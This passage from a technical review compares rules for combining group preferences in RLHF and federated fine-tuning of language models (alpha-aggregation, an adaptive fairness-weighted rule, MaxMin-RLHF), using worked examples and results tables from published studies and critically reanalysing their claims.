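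The last step still involves a welfare choice. Suppose a question has two options, and the first is chosen by 80 per cent of people in country A, 70 per cent in country B and 20 per cent in country C. The model gives a single estimate of this share for all three countries, and each country's score is 1 minus the distance between the estimate and its true share.

| Rule | Model's estimate | A's score | B's score | C's score |
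|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 50% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Maximum | 20%, for example | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The average rule picks the median country, because moving the estimate by one point changes every country's score by the same amount. It would still pick 70 per cent if C's share were zero. The minimum rule picks the midpoint between the two extremes. Under the maximum rule, an exact match with any one country gets the best score, so 20, 70 and 80 per cent are equally good.

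### Alpha-aggregation and its axioms

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a family of rules that includes these three. If person i gives an answer a reward of rᵢ and there are N people, the combined reward is

(1/α) ln((1/N) Σᵢ e^(αrᵢ)),

or the plain average when α = 0. As α falls without limit the rule approaches the minimum, and as it rises without limit it approaches the maximum. In the example with three countries, α = −5 gives an estimate of 55 per cent.

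Alpha-aggregation uses the same formula as TERM if we treat the reward as minus the loss, so that α equals −t. But TERM applies it to each client's average loss, while alpha-aggregation applies it to the rewards for each answer separately.

Park and colleagues derive the family from six axioms of social choice theory:

- Raising one person's reward, with the others unchanged, is an improvement.
- It doesn't matter which person gets which reward.
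- Small changes in rewards don't cause sudden changes in the ranking.
- People who get the same reward from two answers don't affect the comparison between them.
- Adding the same constant to everyone's reward doesn't change the ranking.
- Transferring reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, so that the gap narrows, is an improvement. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

Only negative values of α favour equality as the last axiom requires. Suppose one answer gives two people rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives both 0.5. With α = −1, the unequal answer has a combined reward of 0.38 and ranks lower than the equal answer, which has 0.50. The two tie with α = 0, and the unequal answer ranks higher with α = 1, at 0.62 to 0.50.

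Ordinary RLHF raises a further problem for the family because comparisons show only differences between rewards. Adding 1 to all of one person's rewards doesn't change that person's predicted choices, but with α = −1 it divides their weight relative to everyone else's by about 2.7. Only the plain average is unaffected by such shifts. Park and colleagues avoid the problem in one theorem by assuming that everyone's rewards have a common lower bound, which can't be checked from comparisons. In the federated studies, all the groups use the same scoring formula, which at least puts their scores on a common scale.

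People can also manipulate these rules. In an example from Park and colleagues, people report how much they like each of two answers, and the server takes the lowest report for each answer and rescales the results. One person's true view is 60 to 40 in favour of the first answer, while everyone else's is 20 to 80. Honest reports give 33 to 67. If the first person instead reports 87 to 13, the result is 60 to 40, which matches that person's true view. Park and colleagues show that charging people for the harm their reports do to others would remove this incentive. The studies by Srewa and colleagues include no such charges and assume that groups score honestly.

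### The adaptive rule

Srewa and colleagues replace the single α with a separate α_g for each group g, based on h_g, the group's average score in earlier rounds. The combined reward is

ln((1/N) Σ_g e^(α_g r_g)), with α_g proportional to e^((1 − h_g)/0.1),

where the α_g add up to 1. When there are many groups with similar histories, every α_g is small, and the rule is close to a weighted average with weights α_g. A group whose past average is 0.05 lower than another's gets about 1.6 times its weight. These are the weights that TERM would give with a tilt of 10 if each client's loss were 1 − h_g, so the rule lies between the average and maximin.

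The server uses the adaptive formula only when scores differ enough between groups. It measures this with a fairness index, which is the average over questions of

1 / (1 + (σ/μ)²),

where μ is the mean of the groups' scores on a question and σ is their standard deviation. If the index is at least 0.9, the server uses the plain average. That threshold is easy to reach. For example, if one group scores 1.0 on every question and another scores 0.5, the index is exactly 0.9, so the server would treat them as equal enough.

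The index measures parity, so it can rise even when everyone is worse off. In a later study, Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-2B on the most common answer to each question before using PPO. With this step, the index on a ranking task rose from 0.827 to 0.831, while the average country's score fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and the worst-off country's from 0.434 to 0.329.

### Comparing the rules on world opinion

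In their 2025 aggregation study, Srewa and colleagues treated each country in the Pew surveys as a client, with data that included 2,554 questions. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it, a small Google language model, with each of the four rules and several ways of scoring answers. They conclude that the adaptive rule was consistently fairer, but parts of the comparison couldn't have shown a difference.

The starting model already had a fairness index of 0.98 when the scores used Wasserstein distance and 0.97 when they used cosine similarity. If the index stayed above 0.9 during training, the adaptive rule was the same as the average rule throughout. The results with cosine scores are consistent with this, as both rules produced models with a fairness index of 0.88, an average of 0.28 and a worst-country score of 0.19 on Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between rankings.

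It is also not entirely clear what "minimum" and "maximum" meant in this study. The paper defines its Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler rewards as distances, where lower is better. Training reduced these distances, so their sign must have been reversed at some stage. If the server combined the distances before that reversal, the minimum rule used the distance for the best-served country and the maximum rule used the distance for the worst-served one.

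The ranking task is a better test, because the starting model's fairness index was below 0.9 and the adaptive formula would have been active at first. The next table shows results from training with the Borda score, which gives credit for each option in the right position, with more credit for positions near the top.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average country | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|---|
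| Before PPO | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule did best on average and on parity, but the average rule did best for the worst-off country. The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score, but its table lists 0.61 as the average. The worst-off country did about as well under the maximum rule as under the adaptive one. This suggests that either countries disagreed little or random variation hid the differences. The paper reports no uncertainties that would help distinguish these explanations. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may be "relatively conducive to cross-group alignment".

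### A minimum for every question

The minimum rule's poor results are not evidence against maximin. The rule takes the minimum separately for each question, while the worst-group score averages each group's results over all questions before taking the minimum, so the two can favour different models.

| | Question 1: A, B | Question 2: A, B | Average for A, B | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
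| Model X | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Model Y | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |

The minimum rule ranks Y above X, even though both groups have higher averages under X. It rules out any bargain in which A gets its way on one question and B on another. A maximin rule based on the groups' averages would rank X first. The adaptive rule is closer to this because it bases its weights on each group's average score in earlier rounds.

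### APPA

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They trained three language models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, on two collections of survey questions. GlobalQA contains the Pew data on countries, and OpinionQA covers groups in the United States such as Republicans, Protestants and people without a high-school diploma. They also raised the fairness threshold to 0.99, which kept the adaptive formula active for longer, and redefined all scores so that higher is better.

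The table gives Borda scores on the ranking task, first for the average group and then for the worst-off one.

| Data and model | Before PPO | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalQA, Gemma | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| GlobalQA, Llama | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| GlobalQA, Qwen | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
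| OpinionQA, Gemma | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| OpinionQA, Llama | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| OpinionQA, Qwen | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The paper's main result is that the adaptive rule improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28 per cent over averaging. This figure comes from the top row, where the score was 0.461 with the adaptive rule and 0.359 with averaging. But the original Gemma model, before any fine-tuning on the survey, already scored 0.434 for its worst-off country, so the adaptive rule's gain over the original model is 6 per cent.

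On OpinionQA, the worst-off group is much further below the average, so the choice of rule should matter more. Yet the adaptive rule raised that group's score by only 0.006 to 0.020 compared with averaging, and the minimum rule raised it more than the adaptive rule did with Llama and Qwen. With Gemma and Qwen, none of the three rules raised the group's score above its level before PPO.

In the other task, the models estimated the share of people who would choose each option. On GlobalQA, the adaptive rule had the highest average and worst-country scores for all three models. It also had the highest average and worst-group scores for Gemma and Llama on OpinionQA, although the adaptive rule beat averaging by less than 0.02 for the worst-off group. But Qwen3-0.6B's average score on OpinionQA was 0.823 with the minimum rule and 0.780 with the adaptive rule. Srewa and colleagues suggest that the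 model was too small to respond well to the adaptive reward.

Much of the adaptive rule's advantage may come from easier training. If training worked equally well under every rule, the average rule should produce the highest average, or very nearly. It does so in only one of the ranking table's six rows. When Qwen estimated shares on GlobalQA, training with the average rule slightly lowered the average, from 0.730 to 0.726, while the adaptive rule raised it to 0.824. The rules differ in whose interests they count, but that can't explain why training to maximise the average failed to raise it.

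The fairness indices are also hard to interpret. For the three models estimating shares on GlobalQA, the minimum rule's index was 0.9995, 0.9994 and 0.9993, and the average rule's was exactly 0.0300 lower each time. But the gap between the average country and the worst-off one was about the same under both rules. The constant 0.0300 difference may come from how the researchers calculated the index.

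In both studies, the groups' "opinions" are predictions from PluralLLM, which Srewa and colleagues use because each country answered only some of the survey questions. If the predictor makes countries look more alike than they are, the conflict will seem milder than it is. The predictions serve as targets for both training and testing, and nobody in these countries rated the language model's answers, so the tests can't detect a language model that has learned the predictor's mistakes.

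### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues developed a version of RLHF that uses the maximin rule, maximizing the average reward of the worst-off group. One developer holds all the comparisons, so the method isn't federated, but a server could apply the same rule to scores from separate clients.

The method first sorts people into groups by their choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their comparisons, retrains each model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. To train the language model, the developer then repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward over all prompts and takes one PPO step to raise that group's reward.

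Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result, in which they prove a lower limit on a group's alignment gap. This gap is the reward the group would get from a language model trained for it alone, minus what it gets from the model trained on the pooled reward. If the group's preferences differ from everyone else's, the pooled reward model differs from the group's own, so training on it produces a different language model. Because training penalizes moving away from the original model, this difference lowers the group's reward. The limit rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data falls.

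The gap is a version of the loss gap, and some group will usually have one under any shared model, including one trained by maximin. So the theorem shows that the pooled model disadvantages an unusual group, but not that maximin is the right way to divide the loss among groups.

In one experiment, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF trained a GPT-2 model to write positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF trained it to write positive, brief ones. These goals barely conflict, because a review can be both positive and short. The experiment is good evidence that pooling preferences can neglect a minority whose wishes would be easy to meet.

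A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating users from pairs of groups with different tastes. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

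| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups in every pair. However, it seems to have used equal numbers of users from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the 1:1 model, over which the minority gained 2 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance, although they all favour MaxMin-RLHF. The majority also gained slightly, which again suggests that the groups' wishes were partly compatible.

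### One answer or several

Srewa and colleagues prompt the language model to say what "a typical group" would choose, without naming the group. In the three-country example, the minimum rule's estimate of 50 per cent isn't true of any of the countries. A reader in country C, where the share is 20 per cent, would learn very little from it about opinion at home or abroad.

Naming the country in the prompt would remove most of this conflict. The same language model could then answer 80 per cent for A and 20 per cent for C, much as PluralLLM gives different predictions to different groups. There is little reason to give all groups a single answer to questions about what people think. The case for a compromise is stronger when a model must treat everyone the same way, such as when a public health service decides how bluntly its chatbot should discuss risks with users it knows nothing about.

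Park and colleagues study reward models for individual people and for clusters. In the individual version, everyone's data trains a shared representation of the answers, and each person has a small set of weights for how much each feature matters to them. The cluster version groups people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Using more clusters reduces bias but leaves less data for each model.

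They tested this on five workers' comparisons of summaries, training on 5,373 comparisons from each worker. With LLaMA 3 8B, both the individual models and a two-cluster version predicted the workers' choices better than a single shared model, and the differences were statistically significant. These five workers had supplied the most comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about people who give feedback only occasionally. They tested alpha-aggregation with rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence instead of different people's rewards, and for this test they published sample summaries rather than measured results.

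Separate models for countries or demographic groups would still leave conflicts inside each group. A model that matched majority opinion in country A would disappoint the 20 per cent who disagree. OpinionQA's groups also overlap, so a Protestant man in the South who votes Republican belongs to four clients at once, and averaging over groups may count him several times. Averaging over countries also gives people unequal influence, because India and Canada get equal weight although India has roughly 35 times as many people. Grouping people by their choices, as Park and Chakraborty's methods do, avoids the overlap but requires enough comparisons from each person to tell which group they belong to.
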